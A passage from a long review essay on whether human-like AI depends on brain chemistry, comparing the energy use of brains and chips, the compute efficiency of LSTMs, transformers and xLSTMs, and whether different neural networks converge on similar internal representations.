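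Chirimuuta can accept Drayson's definition without weakening her argument much, because a computation could be medium independent by definition and still be impractical in every medium except one. Piccinini's example is a stronger challenge to her argument because it is evidence about how much a network without chemistry can do, though matching part of vision is far less than matching a brain.

The completeness condition also has an unclear scope. Chirimuuta limits it to cognitive functions, since no one expects a silicon brain to maintain cell membranes, but later in the same paper she argues that no clear line separates the brain's cognitive functions from its other functions. Coffee, for example, affects attention by binding to particular molecules. If a replacement brain has to respond to coffee in the same way, it will need something very like the original chemistry, and practical medium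 dependence becomes true almost by definition. Otherwise, the condition needs a criterion for which capacities count.

Someone could also accept the whole argument and still expect digital AI to match people at every intellectual task without imitating neurons, as a calculator already does for multiplication. Chirimuuta uses "human-like" AI to mean a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's own algorithms. She allows that neural networks may already have, or may develop, an "alien" kind of information processing that people might want to call intelligence. Her argument is therefore mainly about routes that copy the brain, and it doesn't establish a minimum for the energy needed to match human performance by other means.

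### Counting joules

Chirimuuta does not estimate how much energy a sufficiently detailed simulation would take, and says that this work remains to be done. Physics does set one limit. Erasing a bit takes a memory from two possible states to one, and the entropy lost from the memory has to go into the surroundings as heat. At temperature T, the minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this Landauer limit is

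E = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The formula includes temperature but not the material, so the limit is the same for neurons and silicon. Both use far more energy than the limit requires. Lemieux and Overton put the energy for multiplying two 16-bit numbers on a chip at 210 femtojoules, or 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The operation turns 32 bits into 16, so a machine that discards the inputs must erase at least 16 bits, which takes at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The chip uses over four million times as much.

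*Brain activity and cognition* (2015) cites measurements of blowfly vision by Simon Laughlin and colleagues, which indicate that neurons use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, or 17 million times the Landauer limit. The paper equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells. But one molecule releases only 5 to 10 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the figure in joules is 50 to 100 times the energy from 10,000 molecules, and neurons may use much less energy per bit than it suggests.

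Whether neurons are much more efficient than modern computers, as the same paper describes them, depends on the operation. A chip uses 110 femtojoules for a 16-bit addition, only about twice what the blowfly uses for a single bit. Fetching data from memory takes 5,500 femtojoules per bit, about 110 times the blowfly figure. Brains store the strengths of their connections at the synapses that use them, while a conventional chip has to fetch its weights from elsewhere. Part of the brain's advantage may therefore come from its layout, which engineers can imitate in silicon.

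Comparisons of whole machines produce much larger gaps. Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, whom Chirimuuta quotes, write that a brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses "up to six orders of magnitude more power", at about 2 megawatts. But 2 megawatts is about 118,000 times 17 watts, which is five orders of magnitude. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives 21 megawatts for the supercomputer Frontier, which is about 1.2 million times the power of a brain, or six orders of magnitude.

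Energy per task is a better measure of efficiency than these ratios, since a cluster's power depends on how many chips its owner bought. Frontier performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, at about 12.5 picojoules (1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ joules) each. At that rate, a language model the size of Chinchilla, which needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, would use less than 2 joules per token on arithmetic. By Lemieux and Overton's figures, fetching its weights would take about 6 more joules per token if it served only one user. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens a minute, and the brain uses about 5 joules per token, which is the same order of magnitude as the model.

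Digital machines look wasteful in training. Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would use about 2 gigawatt-hours at Frontier's energy efficiency. That is nearly 700 times the 3 megawatt-hours that a brain uses in its first twenty years at 17 watts. For a model at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ratio would be nearly 12,000.

These estimates are rough. Real training runs fall short of a machine's rated speed, which raises the energy per operation, but AI chips use less precise arithmetic than Frontier's rating assumes, which lowers it. Chinchilla also can't do most of what a twenty-year-old can, and a speaker's brain does much more than produce words. Still, the comparison shows that a digital machine can produce fluent text using about as much energy as a brain uses in speaking, without any of the brain's chemistry.

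*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* concludes that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. This conclusion depends on how many operations a superintelligence would need, which thermodynamics does not determine.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a machine erases information. Ordinary logic gates do this constantly. If an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been any of three pairs. A reversible gate preserves enough information to recover its inputs, so the limit sets no minimum on the heat it releases.

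In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible machines can carry out any computation. The machine keeps a record of its steps, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards, which clears the record without irreversibly erasing any information. This takes extra time, and the record needs memory in proportion to the number of steps unless the machine recomputes parts of it. Physical designs also tend to save energy only when they run slowly. For this reason, *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that reversible computing is unlikely to work at the speeds that conventional processors need, let alone those a superintelligence would need. Engineers could compensate by running many slow devices in parallel, but this would need more hardware and help only with work that can be divided up.

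Present chips use so much more energy than the Landauer limit that engineers could make them vastly more efficient without reversible logic. Reversible designs could still help before chips reach that limit, because they can recover much of the electrical energy in each signal, which ordinary circuits turn into heat.

A reversible computer would give the same answers as an ordinary one, so it would only change which computations people can afford. Much cheaper operations could make detailed brain simulations feasible. Chirimuuta's definition of practical medium dependence sets aside unrealistic future technologies, so a brain that meets the definition now might no longer meet it if such simulations became realistic.

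### Hinton's two paths

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, starts from nearly the same premise as Chirimuuta but reaches a very different conclusion. In a 2023 lecture that the Centre for the Future of Intelligence announced as *Two Paths to Intelligence*, he contrasted digital computation with a kind of analogue computation he calls "mortal".

Digital hardware needs a lot of power and precise manufacture, but it lets the same program run identically on different machines. Hinton reasons that designers could give up this separation of software from hardware if computers learn what to do instead of following instructions. An analogue chip can use physics to do its arithmetic. The current through a component equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, so if voltages represent a network's activity and conductances represent its weights, the components do the multiplication.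 The currents then add up where wires join. No two such chips are exactly alike, and each would learn settings that suit its own irregularities. Those settings would not work properly on another chip, so what a chip had learned would be lost when it failed.

A mortal computer can still teach a successor, which learns to imitate its outputs, but Hinton describes this as slow and painful. Digital copies can share what they learn directly. Thousands of copies of one model can study different data and then average the changes to their weights. For a model of Chinchilla's size at 16 bits per weight, one exchange carries about 1.1 × 10¹² bits. A page of 500 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, carries at most about 8,300 bits. Much of the information in the weight exchange is redundant, and a student that sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible token learns more than it would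 from the text alone, but the difference is still enormous.

Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from errors. It needs an accurate model of the network's calculations, and no such model exists for an analogue chip with unknown irregularities. Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

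Copying also reduces the training energy per system. The 2 gigawatt-hours for Chinchilla's training would be needed only once. Divided among 700 copies, that is about as much energy per copy as a brain uses in twenty years. If an analogue device could learn the same things with a hundredth of the energy, but each device had to learn separately, training more than a hundred of them would take more energy than training Chinchilla once. The analogue devices might still use less energy to run.

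Some readers doubt that the choice is so stark. In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer the gears to ascension (2023) suggests that engineers could scan an analogue chip, transfer an approximate copy, and then train the copy to imitate the original more closely. The same writer expects most of the benefit to come from doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored, which does not require mortal hardware. Another commenter doubts that mortal computers would be widely used unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper, because a model that people can duplicate is so much more valuable. Neither commenter offers measurements, but the figures for fetching data from memory support the point about storage.

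Existing brain-inspired chips also suggest that a machine can save energy and remain copyable. *Is the mind a program?* (2024), a forum essay arguing that evolution does not separate software from hardware, says that neuromorphic computers can be 10,000 times more energy efficient than ordinary processors. Its example, Intel's Pohoiki Springs, uses digital silicon chips, so any energy it saves cannot come from a special material or from giving up exact copies.

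If Chirimuuta's argument is right, living tissue may be the only feasible basis for human-like AI, though she calls the engineering currently unrealistic. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Chips With Neural Tissue Aim to Make AI More Energy Efficient*, David Gracias's team has kept chips with neural tissue alive and working for up to a month under continuous monitoring. The chips are fragile and depend on bulky laboratory equipment, and researchers do not yet know how to train neurons on a large scale. A replacement chip would also have to relearn, by imitation, whatever the previous one had learned during its month.

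## Architectures compared at equal compute

Engineers using ordinary digital chips can choose among many network designs. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, jbetker (2023) argues that this choice does not affect the finished model's behaviour, which is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". jbetker had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI and noticed that networks trained on the same data kept turning out alike. For example, large enough image generators produced the same images whether they used convolutional layers or a transformer. On this view, the architecture and training settings affect only how efficiently a model turns compute into a good fit to its data.

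The post is a few paragraphs long and gives no measurements. Its claim applies only to models with "enough weights and training time", so it could be true however much the architectures differ in the compute they need. To test the claim, researchers have to find out whether architectures that fit their data equally well are equally capable, and how much compute each one needs to reach that fit.

### What equal loss predicts

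Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared architectures at equal loss in *LLMs on the Line* (2025). They trained a transformer with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model with 420 million on three collections of text. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a state forward as a recurrent network does and uses no attention. The researchers added published models, for a total of over 6,000 saved checkpoints, and plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on test questions.

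The checkpoints of one design trained on one dataset fell along a curve. Training on different data produced a clearly different curve, but replacing the transformer with Mamba hardly changed it. The choice of tokens had a minor effect, and model size and optimiser settings had little or none. Two models that reach the same loss on the same data should therefore do about equally well on the tests, which is much of what jbetker claimed.

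But the evidence comes mostly from weak models. The test loss measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, which can rise while the model still chooses wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba never did better than chance. The curves also omit compute, so two architectures can lie on the same curve but need very different amounts of compute to reach the same point.

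### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old method reaches a certain loss with compute C and a new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function of compute, because a new method may save more compute at one scale than at another. Earlier work mostly treated it as a single number.

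One study replaced the components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer one at a time to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The largest gain in efficiency, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers that enter each layer's main operation instead of those that leave it. Using the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent with momentum reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67. A newer way to encode positions gave a factor of 1.44 and a newer activation function 1.17, while changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

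Multiplied together, the separate estimates implied that four of the newer components should have made the transformer 3.55 times as efficient as an early one, but combined they made it only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would overstate the modern engine's contribution.

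These improvements fell far short of 22,000, so the researchers next tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained three families of models on the same web text: modern transformers, "retro" transformers with four components changed back to older versions, and LSTMs. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. For each family, they tuned the learning rate and recorded the lowest loss at each level of compute.

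To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach a stricter target of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.4 to choosing among about 80. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

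### How the gap grows

Some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and no model can remove it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this irreducible loss at 1.9. The excess above it falls as a power of compute:

excess loss = A × C^(−α).

The exponent α says how fast the loss falls, and A sets the starting level. To find the relative cost of an LSTM and a transformer with the same loss, set their two expressions equal and solve for the LSTM's compute. This gives

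C_LSTM / C_transformer = k × C_transformer^(r − 1),

where r is the transformer's exponent divided by the LSTM's, and k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, r is 1 and the gap stays the same at every scale. If r is 1.2, each tenfold rise in the transformer's compute multiplies the gap by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

The measured difference is larger. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so r is about 1.39 and each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4. The retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern one's, so its gap with the modern transformer grows by a factor of only about 1.1. Refining the transformer reduced the compute needed by a nearly constant factor, while the reduction from replacing the LSTM grew with scale.

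Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360. This breaks down into three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer;
- 3.7 from balancing model size and data better;
- 2.6 from everything else, including a factor of 2 for mixture of experts that they took from other studies.

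Because the factors multiply, the researchers measure each one's share of the total gain by its logarithm. The gains from the first two changes, both of which depend on scale, make up log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or 88% of the total.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 rather than measuring it in an experiment. They assumed that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues was correct, then worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* instead. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴. They do not know which advice developers followed.

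If these estimates are right, better methods have helped developers with large compute budgets far more than those with small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. If developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts transformers, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% could predict years of further progress even if nobody was improving on the transformer.

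### How far to trust the extrapolation

By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer run in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The figures for 2023 are extrapolated to about 65,000 times the compute of any run in the experiments, so small errors in the exponents can change them greatly. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

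Even the gap of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at several times that much compute. The gap of 7.9 also comes from the fitted curves, and it is 5.9 when measured from individual training runs.

The LSTM may not have had a fair chance either. The training algorithm traced errors back through only 32 tokens of each 128-token text, so the LSTM had little opportunity to learn longer connections. Its single layer is less of a concern, because a two-layer version did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers well, but they have published very little on doing the same for LSTMs.

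### Studies that found equal exponents

Earlier studies mostly found that changing the architecture did not change the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on increasingly large portions of several datasets and searched for the best model size for each portion. They compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which are structured quite differently. For both, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of −0.0656 to within 1%. Two different speech recognition designs also had the same exponent as each other, −0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures lower the whole curve without making it steeper.

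Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, found the same in machine translation. They trained two kinds of transformer and a hybrid that read the source text with a transformer and wrote the translation with an LSTM. Each model had about 300 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from 1 million to 512 million sentence pairs. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three, so a developer can make up for a slightly worse architecture with a fixed factor of extra data. By their fitted constants, the hybrid needs about 8% more data than a transformer with the same two-part structure, as long as data, not model size, limits performance.

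Some changes to the data did alter the exponent. It fell from about 0.28 to about 0.19 when Bansal and colleagues used machine translations as the source sentences. This supports jbetker's emphasis on the dataset.

These studies conflict less with Gundlach and colleagues' findings than they appear to. Neither compared a pure LSTM with a transformer, and Bansal and colleagues say they do not know whether their finding holds for very different architectures. Both studies measured how loss falls with data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how it falls with compute. Two architectures can have the same exponent for data but different exponents for compute if one needs its parameter count to grow faster than the other's.

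Hestness and colleagues found that two-layer and four-layer LSTMs had the same exponent for data, 0.0656, but the best model size grew as the data to the power of 0.69 for two layers and 0.78 for four. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, it grows as the data to the power of 1.69 and 1.78. Dividing 0.0656 by each gives exponents for compute of about 0.039 and 0.037. The ratio between the compute the two networks need to reach the same loss would then grow by about 13% for every tenfold rise in compute.

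Gundlach and colleagues also cite some independent evidence for the LSTM's lower exponent. A 2021 study of speech by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs.

### A recurrent network that keeps up

The LSTM's poor scaling does not mean that all recurrent networks scale poorly. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares a redesigned LSTM with ordinary transformers in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The redesigned LSTM's layers can process a training text in parallel, and their arithmetic grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of full attention grows faster. The largest run used several hundred thousand times as much compute as the largest run in the earlier LSTM experiments.

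The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget tested. Its scaling exponents were 0.046 or 0.047, depending on the amount of training data per parameter, and the transformer's were between 0.047 and 0.050. These fits use the whole loss, without subtracting an irreducible part, so the exponents are not comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Because the two architectures' exponents are so similar, the gap in the compute they need to reach the same loss changes only slowly with scale.

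Beck and colleagues attribute the xLSTM's advantage to model size. When they picked the best model size for each compute budget, both architectures fell close to a single line relating loss to the number of parameters. The xLSTM uses less compute to relate tokens to one another, so the same budget allows a larger network. This closely fits jbetker's view, because the architecture seems to affect little besides how many parameters a developer can train on a given budget.

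The transformer's exponents are slightly higher, so it might eventually catch up on texts of a fixed length. A likely reason is that attention takes up a smaller share of the arithmetic as networks get wider. At the 8,192 tokens used in most of these runs, attention roughly doubles the compute for a network about 700 numbers wide but adds only a sixth for one 4,096 wide. Longer texts favour the xLSTM, both in training and in use. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it took 30–50% less time to produce its first token than a transformer of the same size.

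The comparison has weaknesses. Both architectures used a training recipe from earlier work on the xLSTM, and several authors work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM code. The researchers measured loss on web text and did not test the models on other tasks. The transformers were basic, without the more efficient attention variants or mixture of experts that many deployed models use.

### When a price becomes a barrier

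If two architectures have the same irreducible loss, the weaker one can match any loss the stronger one reaches, given enough compute, data and parameters. If the LSTM's irreducible loss were higher than the transformer's, no amount of compute would let it match the lowest losses a transformer can reach. Gundlach and colleagues found irreducible losses near 1.9 for all three families, but their best models' losses were still about 2 higher, too far away to rule out a small difference in irreducible loss between the families.

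Even with equal limits, a gap that grows with scale can make some models infeasible to train. On the extrapolated curves, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²². That is very expensive, but it is less than twice the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. An LSTM would need more than 10²⁹ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²⁵. At its rated speed, the supercomputer Frontier could do that transformer's arithmetic in about 70 days, but the LSTM's arithmetic would take over 2,000 years, even ignoring the delay from reading tokens in order. At 20 tokens per parameter, the LSTM would also need around 600 trillion tokens of text, over 400 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on, and a developer might not be able to get that much at any price.

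These numbers depend on curves that nobody has tested at anything near this scale, and a modest error in the exponents would change them enormously. But with any lasting difference in exponents, the weaker architecture eventually becomes too expensive at some level of capability, even though it could reach that level in principle. The xLSTM and the transformer show no such difference so far, so the choice between them still looks like a question of price.

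Small experiments can also favor the wrong architecture. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM would have the lower loss. The crossing may not be real, because it is well below the range of the experiments. But a new architecture with a better exponent could look worse than a transformer in every test its inventors can afford, and they might abandon it without learning that it would do better with more compute.

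## Whether different networks form the same internal representations

Two networks can give the same answers using different internal procedures, as the clock and pizza networks do for modular addition. But those networks were tiny, and each learned a single task. If large networks trained on broad data all organise that data the same way, the route has little effect on internal structure.

### Comparing networks by their neighbours

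A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which is its representation of that input. To compare two networks, researchers check whether inputs with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other. They can't compare the lists directly, because one network may use 1,000 numbers and another 4,000, and the tenth number in one has no special connection with the tenth in the other.

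One such measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input i, take the k inputs closest to it in network A and the k closest in network B, and count how many are in both sets. The score is the average over all n inputs:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Suppose two networks represent each word by a single number:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
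| Network B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

With k = 2, every word except "horse" has the same two neighbours in both networks. The nearest words to "horse" are "dog" and "cat" in A but "car" and "dog" in B. The score is (1 + 1 + ½ + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.9. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here but only about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and k = 10.

Distance has little effect on this measure. Moving "car" and "bus" to 500 and 501 in network A would leave the score unchanged, but it would change the result of a global measure such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

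### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and text as shadows of a single world.

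They first compared 78 image models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks gave each image similar neighbours, while the neighbours varied more among weaker models.

They then compared image models with language models. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to an image model and the captions to a language model, and checked whether the two models had the same neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that about 1.6 of each input's ten neighbours were the same on average. This is about sixteen times the chance level but far from the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, so part of the gap probably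 comes from what captions leave out.

They suggest three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best one.
- Training favours simple solutions, and this preference may get stronger as networks grow.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. A common training method teaches a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under ideal training, the similarity between the representations of a and b becomes, up to a constant,

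log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

This is the logarithm of how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Each event matches exactly one image and one caption, so these probabilities are the same for images and captions, and the two networks learn the same similarities. The proof doesn't hold if an observation leaves something out. For instance, a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

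Huh and colleagues also point out that researchers tend to build systems that suit the available hardware and resemble human thinking, so existing models may be alike partly because people made similar choices. The 78 models are not a random sample of possible routes. The argument also applies only to systems that have to do many things well. Narrow systems can use shortcuts, which could become more attractive if energy or compute runs short.

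### Correcting for size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even when their representations have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each input. When the width is large and the sample of inputs is small, unrelated representations partly match by chance. For CKA, this false similarity grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs, while the chance level for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

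The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, then recalculated the highest score. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes

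(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. If the threshold is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 falls to 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models were more alike in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. The researchers treat this as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not as proof that there is none.

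*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. In the example above, both trees run cat–dog–horse–car–bus, so they share all four links. Tree overlap also remained after the correction for size, and it generally increased with capability. Agreement about which inputs belong together therefore extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

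Next they required the distances to match as well. After putting both networks' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln(d_A / d_B)| / t),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks, and a smaller t is stricter. At t = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network counts for half. At t = 0.0001, a difference of just 0.01% cuts the weight to 0.37. As t fell, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened, both locally and globally. Nobody would expect separately trained networks to match to one part in ten thousand, so the gradual weakening at milder settings is more informative than the result at the strictest one.

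Even where networks form similar representations, it is unclear what they are converging on, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained models share semantic structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. This objection is partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues propose a candidate representation, one whose similarities are given by their formula.

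*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the deeper difficulty that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. Suppose a network responds the same way to horses and to cows in poor light. Its internal state could stand for "horse" or for "horse or badly lit cow", and a second network that made the same confusion would match it perfectly. Networks could therefore agree because they share errors or because they represent the world accurately.

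### Architecture or training data

If networks form different internal representations, the cause could be their architecture or their data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compares four small language models from four companies. In three of them (Qwen2, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B), each token attends only to earlier tokens. The fourth, FLAN-T5, reads text with a component that attends in both directions.

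The middle layers of the first three models were more similar to one another by CKA (0.16 to 0.42) than to those of FLAN-T5 (at most 0.11). Because every pair came from two different companies, Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the type of architecture predicts CKA similarity better than the company or the training data. Neighbour overlap did not separate the groups, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 among the first three and from 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5.

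CKA also gave an odd result for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the only pair the study compared in both trained and untrained form. It was above 0.8 with random weights and below 0.02 after training, possibly because a few very large activations dominated the calculation. Neighbour overlap instead rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30, as one would expect if training creates the similarity. FLAN-T5 was also the only model of its type and had a different training task, so the pair is weak evidence that architecture matters more than data.

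### Two networks that draw the same skull

None of these comparisons holds behaviour fixed. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did so in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by using networks simple enough to check the output for every input. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image was produced by a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm made variants of their networks by changing weights and occasionally adding units. Picbreeder had no target image, but one line of descent led to an image of a skull.

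Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into standard layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two networks' images look identical.

Since the only inputs are positions, each unit's activity can also be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and later layers build on it, while some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry seems to be missing until the final layer, and the units' images are irregular patchworks. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's kind of structure a unified factored representation, because each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate. They call the other kind a fractured entangled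 representation, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated features.

Gradually changing a single weight makes the difference visible in the output. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In a Picbreeder apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the skull trained by gradient descent, changing any weight just distorts the picture. Orderly features could still be hidden there as combinations of units, but the difference remained when the researchers looked for such combinations and when they moved the weights in random directions.

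They attribute this to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them resembled a skull, and later generations inherited that symmetry, whereas gradient descent trained directly on the finished picture. Having a target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when it had to reproduce a given image. Picbreeder's users also tended to favour images that led to interesting variants, so in effect they selected networks that responded well to changes in their weights, the property that the single-weight tests measure.

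### Does this happen in larger models?

The skull network is tiny, with 24 distinct patterns of activity among its units, and training it to draw one picture does little to favor a general rule for symmetry. The first of the three reasons for convergence predicts agreement only among networks that have to do many tasks, so the skull is not a counterexample to the Platonic hypothesis. A better test would be to train one network on thousands of different skulls and see whether it develops a single mechanism for symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it.

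*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find orderly solutions even in small, simple layered networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. If so, a network's architecture affects which internal structure training finds.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on odd failures. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its correct answers could come from a single procedure for addition or from separate procedures that cover more cases. GPT-3's failure is ambiguous too, since a model with a single procedure could still misread a question about animals. Studies of models' internal workings are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite one that found that Anthropic's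 model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the total.

### Effects on later learning

Internal disorder could make a network harder to teach even if the network does its current task perfectly. Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* by training networks on changes to one part of what they had learned and measuring the damage to the rest.

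Their simplest example is the function

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

They hand-built a network that uses this formula, so that one later weight can change the slope on both sides. They then trained it only on positive values of x, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, for 20 rounds. The hand-built network kept its accuracy on negative values much better than networks that had learned the function from examples. But this worked well only if the slope changed in small steps. The hand-built network also lost its advantage when the new target was a sawtooth wave.

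The Picbreeder networks behaved similarly. After 30 rounds of training on a region such as the mouth, they preserved the rest of the image better than networks trained by gradient descent. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds lost much of the rest of the image. Most of the target images came from varying a weight in the Picbreeder network itself, which could have favoured it. Lehman and Stanley therefore also used an image editor to make targets with a smaller nose and a differently opened mouth. The Picbreeder networks kept their advantage on these targets, though not all the edited images worked equally well.

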